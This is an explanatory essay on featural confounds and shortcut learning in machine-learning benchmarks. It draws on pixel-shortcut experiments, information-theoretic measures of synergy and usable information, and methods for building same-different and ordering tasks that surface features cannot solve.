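# Featural confounds in generalisation benchmarks: designing tasks that surface features cannot solve

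## What is a featural confound?

A featural confound is a surface property of test items that happens to correlate with the correct answer. A system that uses this property can score well without making the inference the test is meant to measure. Hummel and Heaton (2025), in *From Basic Affordances to Symbolic Thought*, describe their tasks as "unsolvable based on featural confounds". The concern is much older than the phrase and arises wherever people use a test score as evidence of an ability.

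In machine learning, such tests are usually benchmarks. A benchmark is a task and a scoring rule, and the score stands in for an ability that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, gives the example of GSM8K, where the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is a set of grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it matches the key exactly. Construct validity is the degree to which the score supports a claim about the ability. A featural confound is one of many reasons it can fail.

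Most systems given these tests have learned from a set of examples called the training set. Researchers hold back other items as a test set, because a system that had only memorised the training items and their answers would score perfectly on those items and be useless on any others. Generalisation means doing well on items outside the training set.

### Same or different

In the same-different task, a learner must decide whether two objects are identical. The objects can be shapes, faces, tones or words. AA denotes a pair that matches, and AB denotes a pair that does not.

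A surface feature is a property of an item or of one of its parts taken alone, such as the left shape being a circle, the right shape being red, or the whole picture being dark. A relation is a fact about how two or more parts compare, such as "same as" or "larger than". You can't tell whether the left shape matches the right one by looking at the left shape alone. A relation can also hold regardless of what the parts are. Hummel and Heaton illustrate this with size: if x is larger than y, and y is larger than z, we can infer that x is larger than z without knowing what the three things are. The task structure is the pattern of relations that determines the correct answer and stays the same when the content changes. In the same-different task, the answer is "same" if the parts match and "different" otherwise.

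Suppose a careless designer builds the whole test from two kinds of picture, circle-circle and circle-square. (This mistake is easy to make if one reads the letters in AA and AB as fixed objects rather than placeholders.) The left shape is always a circle, so the answer depends only on the right shape, where a circle means "same" and a square means "different". A learner could score 100% by looking only at the right shape, without ever comparing the two. If that learner were then shown two squares, it would answer "different".

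Confounds are seldom this complete, but a partial one can still mislead. Suppose a test has 100 matching pairs and 100 non-matching pairs, with shapes drawn from a large stock. A star happens to appear in 70 of the matching pairs and only 20 of the non-matching ones. The rule "star means same" is then right on 70 matching pairs and 80 non-matching pairs, or 75% of the test, while guessing would score 50%. A reader who saw only the 75% might well conclude that the learner partly understood sameness.

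The literature has several terms for this, with slightly different meanings. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to clarify them, uses "spurious correlation" for data in which an input feature correlates with the answer but is irrelevant to the task as its designers intend it. A "shortcut" appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation, so a dataset can contain a confound that a given system never uses. The survey also cautions that in causal inference "confounder" means a common cause of two things. Its running example is sorting photographs into landbirds and waterbirds. A bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which label it gets, so they are the confounder in the causal sense, while the watery background is only a correlate. Machine-learning papers often call the background the confounder instead,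 and "featural confound" follows that looser usage.

A feature is a confound only relative to the inference that someone wants to measure. In the bird example, if the task were to classify habitats, the background would be the right thing to look at and the bird would be the distraction.

### One pixel in fifty thousand

Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020), in *Hiding a plane with a pixel*, tested whether a learner would use a clue far more trivial than the right-hand shape, a single pixel. Their learners were convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image and combine the results over many layers. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as airplanes and horses, with 6,000 images in each. They enlarged every photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 in total, and replaced one pixel. Its position and colour varied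 a little from image to image but clustered around different values for each category. The rest of the photograph remained, so a network could still learn what an airplane looks like.

They used two well-known networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-101, and mostly started from versions already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They then trained each network on the altered images and tested it on three versions of the test images: one with the pixel as it was in training, one with the pixels swapped between categories, and one without the pixel. A network that had learned the shapes of objects should do about equally well on all three.

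With the pixel as in training, both networks were nearly perfect. With the pixel swapped, accuracy fell to chance (10% for ten categories) or below. Guessing would still get a tenth of the images right, so a network that scored below chance must have been relying on a feature that pointed to the wrong category. With the pixel removed, accuracy was close to chance, although ResNet-101 did somewhat better than VGG-16 and may have been using a little of the photograph as well. In an earlier version of the experiment, Malhotra and Bowers (2019), in *The contrasting roles of shape in human vision and convolutional neural networks*, kept the pixel identical across all the images of a category, and swapping it reduced accuracy to zero.

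Two follow-up experiments in the 2020 paper weaken the objection that the networks never had a reason to learn the photographs properly. In the first, VGG-16 trained on unaltered CIFAR-10, reaching nearly 90%, and then trained again with the pixel added. Afterwards it scored 0% on swapped images and close to chance on images with no pixel, so it had learned to use the pixel and could no longer classify the photographs without it. In the second, only three of the ten categories carried a pixel. The network learned the other seven from the photographs, again at nearly 90%, but still relied on the pixel for the three that had one.

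Real datasets rarely contain a clue this dependable, so Malhotra and colleagues put the pixel in only some of the training images. When 90% of the images had the pixel, accuracy on clean images was around 70%, compared with around 90% for a network that had never seen it. When 70% had the pixel, much of this loss disappeared, but not all of it.

*One-Pixel Shortcut* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result. The researchers wanted to stop people from training networks on images without permission, so they altered one pixel in each image to make any network trained on them useless. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean test images fell from 94.01% to 15.56%. They tested six architectures, including compact vision transformers, which are designed differently from ordinary convolutional networks, and none exceeded 22.19%.

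These results do not mean that such networks are blind to shape. Malhotra and colleagues would expect a network to learn shape if shape were the best clue available. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, give evidence that the networks can use the arrangement of an object's parts. Scrambling that arrangement inside the network greatly reduced accuracy on line drawings, which contain few other clues, but reduced it much less on colour photographs of animals. The pixel experiments do show that the networks did not favour shape when something else predicted the answer. People seem to favour it. In *Feature blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), human learners in an unfamiliar environment relied on shape and overlooked other features, even ones that predicted the category better. Someone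 who checks a test by looking through its items may therefore never notice the clue that a network uses to get the answer.

### From one pixel to a principle

Hummel and Heaton cite the pixel study for the general principle of neural modelling that many networks can learn to exploit any feature that predicts the correct response. This principle does not determine which of several predictive features a particular network will use. That depends only partly on how strongly each feature predicts the correct response.

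Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated artificial data with two features, one that agreed with the label 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but easier to extract. When the second feature was sufficiently easier to extract, networks relied on it more. The same happened with simple images of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape partly predicted the label. ResNet-18 favoured the colour of the circle, which took up more of the image, even when the square's colour was more predictive. Size cannot be all that determines availability, since even a single pixel can be a shortcut. Presumably a nearly fixed colour at a nearly fixed position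 is easy to extract for other reasons.

A test designer cannot safely leave a weak clue in a task just because the proper solution predicts the answer better, since a network may rely on the weak clue anyway. As a precaution, Hummel and Heaton made the features of the objects in their tasks uninformative about the answer.

### Why new test items do not expose the problem

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to split the items at random, train on one part and test on the other. This detects memorisation of the training items but not a confound, because a random split puts the confound in both parts. If a star appears in 70% of the matching pairs used for training, it will appear in about 70% of those held back, so a rule that uses the star to predict "same" will work about equally well on both.

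*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. At least three rules fit the original pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count the white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. All three give the right answer on pictures from that source, so adding more of these pictures cannot show which rule a network has learned.

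In the pixel experiment, the test that left the pixel as it was in training was an ordinary held-out test. The networks scored nearly perfectly on photographs they had not seen before, which on its own would have suggested excellent object recognition. The swapped and pixel-free versions exposed the networks' reliance on the pixel because they differed systematically from the training data. Machine-learning researchers call such test items out-of-distribution. Collecting more data from the same source is no substitute for testing on them. Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

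It helped that the experimenters had planted the pixel themselves and knew exactly what to move, whereas someone building an ordinary benchmark has no list of the surface features that could give away the answer.

### Leaked answers and wrong keys

Two other faults can also make a benchmark score misleading, and they call for different repairs.

A leak, or contamination, occurs when test items appear in the training data, so that a system can recall the answers. In the same-different task, the learner would already have seen this exact picture of two circles labelled "same". Leaks are a real danger for language models, whose training text covers much of the public internet, and Bean and colleagues found that 38.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Writing new items fixes a leak, but it does not remove a confound if the new items are made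 in the same way as the old ones, as the example of the stars and moons shows.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks multiple-choice questions separately for contamination and for shortcuts, found that contaminated questions tended to be easier for language models, while questions containing shortcuts tended to be harder. Looking for confounds only among the questions that every model gets right may therefore miss some of them.

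A mislabelled item has the wrong answer in the key, such as two circles marked "different". It usually penalises a system that has grasped the task, whereas a confound rewards one that has not. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the faulty items in *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard expert questions, the scores of eight language models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points on average, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong.

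Errors in an answer key can also create a featural confound if they follow a pattern that a system can use to predict the labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes items whose labels favour a response that meets a surface constraint, such as a format, even though the rejected response served the request better. A system that judges responses only by format would do well on those items.

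Scattered errors are also easier to find than a confound that runs through a whole test. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) use statistics on models' answers to flag suspect questions, assuming that all the questions measure one underlying ability. Across nine widely used benchmarks, up to 84% of the flagged questions had real problems. A question with a wrong answer key stands out because models' results on it don't fit their results on the other questions. A confound shared by every question creates no such mismatch, so the benchmark may look consistent.

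## What does it mean for features to carry no information about the answer?

If a test's input carried no information about the answer, nobody could do better than guess. Every picture, for example, would leave "same" and "different" exactly as likely as they were before the learner looked. The tasks that Hummel and Heaton describe are solvable, so their input must carry information about the answer. That information lies in the relations among the parts of an item, or in the relation between an item and an example that comes with it, and no single feature carries any of it when taken alone.

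### Counting in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a question with two equally likely answers. If the two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, the uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). This is about 0.47 bits when the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and 0 when the answer is certain. The information a clue carries about the answer is the average drop in uncertainty once you know the clue.

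Suppose a same-different test uses two symbols, and the pairs AA, BB, AB and BA are equally likely. Two of the four match, so the learner starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. If it sees only that the left symbol is A, the pair is equally likely to be AA or AB, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same is true if it sees only that the left symbol is B, or if it sees only the right symbol.

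| What the learner sees | Probability of "same" | Information about the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Left symbol only | 1/2, whatever the symbol | 0 bits |
| Right symbol only | 1/2, whatever the symbol | 0 bits |
| Both symbols | 1 or 0 | 1 bit |

This pattern is exclusive-or, a function of two binary inputs that gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, treat it as the standard example of synergy, which is information that the inputs carry jointly but none carries alone. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish synergy from unique information, which only one part carries, and redundant information, which several parts each carry. The designer of a same-different test wants all the information about the answer to be synergistic.

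A task can depend on two parts and still fail this standard. Suppose the question is whether both shapes are circles, and each shape is a circle or a square with equal probability. If the left shape is a square, the answer is no, whatever the right shape is. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) calculates that for this function, logical "and", each input alone provides 0.311 of the 0.811 bits of total information, and only 0.189 bits are synergistic.

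The answer can also depend on the relation between an item and an example. In one common design, the learner sees a sample pair and two choice pairs, and must pick the choice that shows the same relation as the sample. If the choices are CC and DE, the right choice is CC when the sample is AA, and DE when the sample is FG. When both kinds of sample are equally common and the choices swap sides at random, the sample and the choices each carry 0 bits on their own about which side is right, but together they carry 1 bit. A learner that can spot a pair of identical letters but ignores the sample will get half the items right, because the answer is now an exclusive-or of relations instead of symbols.

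### One time in k

"Same" and "different" were equally common in the four-pair test only because it had two symbols. Suppose a designer adds variety by filling each position at random from k symbols. Whatever the left symbol is, the right one matches it with probability 1/k. With ten symbols, "same" is the right answer one time in ten, and a learner that always answers "different" scores 90%.

In this test, each symbol alone still carries 0 bits of information about the answer, since seeing the left symbol does not change the odds. But a learner can pick up the base rate of the answers from its training items without examining any of them closely, which leaves only about 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove.

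The obvious fix is to choose the answer by coin toss, then fill in the symbols. This restores the even odds and keeps each position uninformative. But ten symbols make 10 matching pairs and 90 non-matching ones, so each matching pair now appears nine times as often as each non-matching pair. A learner could exploit this by tracking which pairs appear most often.

### Why the symbols must also be new

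A learner can score 100% on the four-pair test without any notion of sameness by memorising the answers for AA, BB, AB and BA. Making each single feature uninformative about the answer does not prevent this, because the learner memorises whole pairs.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) illustrates this with four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no word alone predicts the label. A learner that memorises the phrases labels all four correctly, but it mislabels "not very good" as positive because that phrase contains "very good". It also has to guess the label of "good" on its own, because it has no stored phrase that matches.

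A designer might also make the pairs neutral. Schwartz and Stanovsky do this for exclusive-or by adding a copy of each item with an extra symbol in front and the opposite label. No pair of symbols then carries information about the answer, but all three together still do, so a learner could memorise triples. If the designer makes every combination neutral, up to the length of the longest item, there is nothing left to learn. Balancing therefore leads to the paradox from the beginning of the section.

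The other way to stop memorisation is to change the symbols between training and test. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024) formalises this with template tasks. A template is a string that can contain ordinary symbols and placeholders, called wildcards and written as Greek letters. To make an item, you replace each wildcard with a symbol. Different wildcards must get different symbols, and no wildcard may get a symbol already in the template. The template ααβST can produce QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β share a symbol, or QQSST, where β becomes the S that is already there.

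A template task is a set of templates, each with an answer. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also require the templates in their analysis to be disjoint, meaning that no string fits two of them, because otherwise the right answer could be ambiguous. The same-different task has the templates αα and αβ, which are disjoint because different wildcards must get different symbols. Without that rule, CC would fit both.

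The answer in such a task survives any renaming of the symbols that fill the wildcards, as long as the renaming is one-to-one and avoids the template's own symbols. If you change every A to Q and every B to R, each item still fits the template it fitted before. A learner generalises to unseen symbols, on this definition, if it answers correctly (within a small error) on every string that fits a template, whether or not that string could have occurred in training. After training on AA, BB, AB and BA, it must label CC "same" and CD "different". A memorised list has no entry for either. (Which networks can do this is a separate matter, on which Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove several theorems.)

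Templates can describe much more than pairs. One example is a short program that sets α to 1 and β to −1, then prints either α or β. Both versions contain the same fixed text, so the output depends only on which variable name is repeated at the end.

Even if a task survives a renaming, though, the arrangement of its symbols can still help predict the answer. Another of their examples asks for the majority symbol in a string of three, using the templates ααα, αβα, ααβ and βαα, with α as the answer each time. If the four templates are equally common, a learner that always repeats the first symbol is right three times out of four, even on symbols it has never seen. New symbols only stop a learner from using what it remembers about the old ones, so a designer has to check separately that no position carries information about the answer.

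### Competency problems and the word "amazing"

With real language, a designer cannot replace all the words with new ones, because the test is about what the words mean. Researchers who work with real language have mostly argued about neutrality instead.

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, define a competency problem as a task in which every label is equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ, typically the presence of a word. This condition is a little stricter than requiring each feature to carry 0 bits of information about the label. In the ten-symbol test with random filling, each symbol carries 0 bits, but "same" has a probability of 0.1 whatever the symbol, so the test is not a competency problem. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that requiring only 0 bits would not affect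 the argument.

The argument itself is bold. Gardner and colleagues hold that in language understanding every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Their example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. A review containing it is more likely than not to be favourable, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear under a negation or in sarcasm, and would not decide on that word alone. The correlation, they argue, reflects how often reviewers use the word in each kind of review. It does not measure whether a machine can put the meanings of words together. (They also model how the habits of the people who write and select items produce such correlations.)

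Such words are prominent in the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches text classifiers for shortcuts, lists the top ten features it found in SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. Most are groups of single words, such as "great" and "excellent" for positive sentences and "worst" and "lazy" for negative ones. A word can also predict the opposite sentiment to the one its meaning suggests. In the Amazon product reviews studied in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024), "problems" predicts a positive review and "fit" a negative one, presumably because satisfied buyers report having no problems and people mention the fit when it is bad. This supports Gardner and colleagues to some extent, since a system that learned only these two correlations would have learned about shoppers' habits.

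"Amazing" still seems different from an accidental clue, and Eisenstein tries to explain why with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" might go with positive reviews in some dataset, but it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the label alone, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it, so in causal terms the label is invariant to changes in the subject but not in the adjective. Eisenstein wants designers to concentrate on clues like "pizza", which predict the label even though changing them would not alter it.

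Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show how hard full neutrality is to achieve. Each sentence has a subject, a verb phrase that may contain a negation, and an adjective. The subject is neutral only if reviewers like pizza and sushi equally often, and the negation is neutral only if it is equally common in positive and negative reviews. For the adjective to be neutral too, exactly half of all reviews must contain a negation, so that half of the positive ones contain a phrase like "wasn't disappointing" and half of the negative ones a phrase like "wasn't great". People do not write like this. If one in ten reviews of each kind contains a negation, and the two labels are equally common, a positive adjective indicates a positive review 90% of the time. A larger grammar adds more conditions, and he concludes that a fully neutral set of natural sentences would be extremely rare.

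The causal criterion also has a gap. When the grammar is perfectly balanced, neither the negation nor the adjective alone predicts the label, yet changing either one reverses the label, just as changing either symbol in AA turns "same" into "different". A feature can therefore be neutral without being irrelevant. Eisenstein thinks that no formal criterion can identify the harmful clues without knowledge of the subject matter. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) has a similar difficulty. It counts a feature as genuine only if it is enough to produce the label in any context, but acknowledges that context can modify almost any feature, so almost every feature would count as spurious. The paper therefore treats spuriousness as a matter of degree.

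Schwartz and Stanovsky object to the goal itself. Readers constantly rely on default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. These defaults are sometimes wrong, but a system trained on data balanced to remove them would lack knowledge that people need to understand each other.

Much of this disagreement concerns what the data are for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for sorting film reviews correctly, and object to it only when the aim is to measure understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky are thinking mainly about training. If a test is meant to measure how well a system combines words into a meaning, it does so badly when the system can score 90% from "amazing" alone, even though the word really is connected with praise. That is a reason to balance the test, but a much weaker reason to remove the word's usual meaning from everything a system learns.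 Tests built from shapes or arbitrary letters largely avoid the dispute, because a circle has no default connection with "same".

### Could "same" be just another feature?

Gardner and colleagues concede that the choice of what to count as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. A sceptic can go much further and argue that a relation is itself a feature. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* describes a relation as dividing all possible combinations of things into those for which it is true and those for which it is false. By that description, "same" is a property that some pairs have and others lack, just as some shapes are red and others are not. If a network contains a unit that switches on whenever the two symbols match, the unit's state is a single feature that carries the full 1 bit of information about the answer.

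Griffith and Koch formalise this by adding a third input, equal to the answer, to exclusive-or. The original two inputs still determine the answer jointly, but the new input does so alone, which makes the synergy redundant even though the original inputs have not changed. Whether the features are "uninformative" therefore seems to depend on which features one lists.

The objection also matters in psychology. *Featural relations in concept learning and generalization* (2025) reports three experiments in which people learned concepts defined by relations between features. Theories based on features alone predicted some of the results, but only on the assumption that learners could use comparisons between features as direct cues, which amounts to counting the relation as another feature. Even so, some of the learners' generalisations fitted relational accounts and not the feature-based ones.

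In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) call a problem type-2 if its regularities become statistically visible only after a systematic recoding of the data. They showed that the right recoding can be hard to find, because the number of possible recodings is infinite and a learner cannot in general search through them all. A sameness unit would make the task easy, but that does not explain how the learner comes to have one.

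### Usable information

A more precise reply is to say who is supposed to find the features uninformative. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of an encrypted message. In the ordinary sense, the encrypted text contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is practically useless. Their measure therefore refers to a class of models, V, and counts only the information that models in that class can extract:

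Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

Here X is the input and Y is the answer. Given an input, each model in V assigns a probability to each answer, and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it assigned to the correct one. Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average loss over all items that a model in V can reach, and Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest with a blank input. The usable information, in bits, is Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X). If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information.

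In the four-pair test, the answer now depends on V:

- For models that see only one position, the usable information is 0 bits.
- It is also 0 bits for models that give each symbol in each position a weight, add up the weights and turn the total into a probability. Any weights that help with some pairs do at least as much harm on others.
- For models that can treat each combination of symbols separately, it is 1 bit.

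Adding the sameness unit to the input lets the models that only add up weights put a large weight on it, which raises their usable information from 0 bits to 1. Processing an input can never increase ordinary information, but Xu and colleagues show that it can increase usable information, as it does when someone decrypts a message. The sameness unit likewise makes the answer easy to read off because the comparison has already taken place.

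An input is "featurally uninformative" if it has no usable information about the answer for models that consider each part separately. A model with a sameness unit is outside that class because the unit compares the parts. A learner that builds this unit for itself has learned the comparison that the test was meant to measure. If the designer supplies the unit, for instance by presenting the two pictures already subtracted from each other, the test no longer measures whether the learner can make the comparison. New symbols also matter, because a unit that switches on only for AA and BB is just a memorised list. If it also switches on for CC, it has captured something general about matching, though it may not represent the relation as a person does.

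A model can score above 50% even when the features carry zero usable bits. For example, a model that adds up weights and applies a sharp cut-off can answer "same" to AA and "different" to the other three pairs, and so score 75%. The formula still counts no usable bits because the same weights put BB, the other matching pair, furthest towards "different", and the logarithm penalises a confident mistake heavily. A designer should therefore check simple models' scores as well as their usable bits.

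Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, estimate the usable information in real datasets by training a model twice, once with the inputs and once with blanks, and comparing the probabilities the two versions assign to the correct answers on held-out items. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, turn this into a test for individual features. They hide everything except the feature, train a model on what is left, and require the usable information to stay below a tolerance they set at 0.01 bits. They tried the test on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a system must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The words shared by the two sentences yielded 0.289 bits with T5-base, compared with 0.969 bits for the full text.

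Shared words complicate a strict division between features and relations, because overlap is itself a relation between the two sentences. However, a system can detect overlap without working out what either sentence means, and overlap does not determine the answer. The models for which a test should be uninformative may therefore need to include some that make simple comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest a milder standard for cases like "amazing". In a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, offensive words alone gave 0.563 of the 0.649 usable bits. Such words can be expected to predict hate speech to some degree, so requiring them to carry 0 bits would be unreasonable. A designer can instead require the rest of the tweet to add some information. The dataset passed with a tolerance of 0.01 bits but failed with a tolerance of 0.1.

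Under this approach, every claim of neutrality is relative to a class of models that someone has to choose. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that the information usable by linear models can be low even when the total information is high, so a check with linear models alone may miss clues that a deeper network will find. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) replaces the hand-picked class with a limit on computing time, and measures how much structure an observer with that limit can extract from data. However, it measures structure in the data as a whole, while a test designer needs to know what the features reveal about one particular answer.

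### Neutral and misleading features

A surface feature that does not help solve a task can be either neutral, so that a system relying on it scores at chance, or misleading, so that such a system scores below chance.

In the earlier example, the rule "star means same" scored 75% because the star appeared in 70 of 100 matching pairs and 20 of 100 non-matching ones. If the designer puts the star in 45 pairs of each kind, the rule is right on 45 matching pairs and 55 non-matching ones, or 50%, and the star is neutral. If the designer reverses the original numbers, putting the star in 20 matching pairs and 70 non-matching ones, the rule is right on 20 matching pairs and 30 non-matching ones, or 25%. The star is then misleading, as the swapped pixels were in the experiments of Malhotra and colleagues.

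A misleading feature still carries information about the answer. The star carries about 0.19 bits in the original test and exactly as much in the reversed one, because a system that knows the clue is usually wrong can use it by choosing the opposite answer. A misleading feature therefore misleads a system only if the system learned to rely on it elsewhere, in training or in earlier experience. If the system gets feedback during the test, or trains on items of the same kind, it can learn the reversed rule and do well again without comparing anything. A neutral feature provides no rule to learn in either direction, so designers who want to train a system on a relation, as well as test it, need neutral features.

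Misleading features are better than neutral ones for detecting whether a system relies on them. A score well below chance on misleading items reveals that reliance, whereas a score at chance on neutral items might come from reliance on the feature, guessing, or misunderstanding the task. But a low score on misleading items does not prove that a system cannot use the relation, because it may detect both and give more weight to the feature. In the match-to-sample task, suppose the sample is AA and the choices are BB and AC. AC shares an object with the sample, and a learner who chooses it may also have noticed that BB has the same relation. If the choices are BB and CD instead, the relation is the only thing either pair shares with the sample.

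Neutrality is a property of a whole set of items, and a feature can still favour one choice on a single item. Suppose an object shared with the sample points to the right choice in half the items and to the wrong one in the other half. Over the whole test the shared object carries 0 bits, and a system that follows it scores 50%, but it gets every item of the first kind right and every item of the second kind wrong. The measure of usable information also has a version for single items. Ethayarajh and colleagues take the log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer with the real input and subtract the one it gives with a blank input. The average over a dataset cannot be negative, because the models in the class can always ignore the input. The difference for a single item can be negative, which means the model would have done better on that item without the input.

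## How can a designer stop surface features from giving the answer away?

Suppose a designer wants to test whether a system can work out an order from separate comparisons, and writes this item: "The elephant is larger than the dog. The dog is larger than the mouse. Which is the largest?" A system that already knows elephants are larger than dogs and mice can answer without using the comparisons. It could also get the item right by picking the first animal mentioned. Designers usually need to combine several techniques to remove such clues, because each technique removes only one kind.

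### New content

The easiest problem to fix is that the elephant's size is already known. If the animals become a dax, a wug and a fep, nobody knows their sizes in advance, and only the sentences can supply the answer. A system trained on the task could still learn something about these three names, so the designer also needs a held-out vocabulary, a set of names kept for the test. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols Through Binding in External Memory*, used 100 images, each showing a different written character, and built the training problems from some of the characters and the test problems from the rest. In the most extreme version of their same-different task, they withheld 98 of the 100, so the networks had to learn "same" and "different" from two characters.

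Invented names remove clues that come from memory but not those that come from position, since the dax is still the first thing in the item. The names can also introduce clues, because one may sound larger than another or resemble a real word.

### Reassigning content to roles

If every name takes every role equally often, what the names suggest no longer matters. In *Honey bees rely on associative stimulus strength*, Giurfa, Lee and Macri (2025) trained bees on five odours ranked from A to E, and shifted the odours along by one rank for each new bee. If bees prefer one odour, that preference is spread evenly over the five ranks, so it cannot be mistaken for knowledge of the order.

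The assignment here is balanced across bees but fixed for any one bee. Wright (2020), in *Towards a resolution of some outstanding issues in transitive research*, likewise matched colours to rod lengths at random for each child, then kept that matching for the whole series. A fixed assignment is fine when the learner is supposed to learn one particular order. But a network that trains on thousands of separate problems would learn the assignment itself, so the designer has to reassign the names from one problem to the next.

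Random assignment also balances a test only on average. If a designer writes 24 items and draws each right answer at random from three names, the chance that each name is right exactly eight times is about one in thirty. For a small test, it is safer to count how often each name is right and make the totals equal.

### Balancing position and length

Counterbalancing means pairing each value of a feature with each answer equally often. In the ordering task in *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning*, for example, the experimenters balance how often each picture appears on each side of the screen. Designers can treat length similarly. If each item has two options, the correct one should be longer in half the items, or the two should always be equally long.

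Balancing only works for features the designer has thought of. Balancing features one at a time is also not enough, because two features that don't predict the answer individually can predict it together, as the two symbols in a same-different pair do. Designers usually deal with this by crossing the features, which means writing one item for every combination of their values.

### Same parts, opposite answers

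A designer can also control for many features at once, without listing them, by writing items in pairs. "The dax is larger than the wug" and "The wug is larger than the dax" contain the same words, but the question "Which is larger?" has a different answer for each. A system that ignores word order must give the same answer to both, so it gets one right and one wrong, whichever features of the words it uses.

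Word order is still a clue, because the rule "choose the first name" gets both items right. If we add "The dax is smaller than the wug" and "The wug is smaller than the dax", that rule gets only two of the four items right. Now only the combination of word order and relation word predicts the answer, and using that combination is most of understanding the sentence.

### Wrong options built like the right one

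The wrong options in a multiple-choice test need the same care. If the choices were "dax", "bicycle" and "Tuesday", a system could answer correctly by picking the only one that appears in the item. The wrong options should therefore differ from the right one only in the relation being tested, as CC and DE did in the match-to-sample example.

Even when the options are similar, comparing them can still give the answer away. If the designer makes each wrong option by changing one detail of the right one, the right one has the most in common with the others. A well-known set of Raven-style puzzles gave away its answers this way.

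### Twenty-four items

The ordering test can now be built properly. Three names, dax, wug and fep, are all three letters long. They can be ranked by size in six ways. For each ranking, the two sentences can come in either order, and both can use "larger" or both "smaller", which makes 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 items. The question is always which of the three is the largest. When the dax is the largest and the fep the smallest, the four versions are:

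| Sentences | Where the answer appears |
|---|---|
| The dax is larger than the wug. The wug is larger than the fep. | First name |
| The wug is smaller than the dax. The fep is smaller than the wug. | Second name |
| The wug is larger than the fep. The dax is larger than the wug. | Third name |
| The fep is smaller than the wug. The wug is smaller than the dax. | Fourth name |

Over the whole set, each name is the right answer 8 times, and the answer falls in each of the four name slots 6 times. A system that always outputs "dax" scores 8 out of 24, or 33%, the same as guessing.

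A system that always picks the first name scores 6 out of 24, or 25%, which is a little worse than guessing. It does worse because the middle-sized one is never the answer, but its name fills two of the four slots. This is a flaw in the task, since a system that crosses out the repeated name and guesses between the other two will score 50%.

The second leak is which name wins each sentence, meaning the one the sentence identifies as larger. The largest name only wins, the smallest only loses, and the middle one does both. Picking one of the two winners at random also scores 50%. Combining the two clues, by picking the winner that appears only once, scores 100%.

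This reasoning is valid, since a thing that nothing else in the series exceeds must be the largest. But the designer wanted to know whether the system can conclude from "dax larger than wug" and "wug larger than fep" that the dax is larger than the fep, and a system can use the rule without comparing those two. New names won't help, because they leave both clues in place. Nor will asking for the smallest in half the items, since a system can look for the loser that appears once.

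### A longer chain

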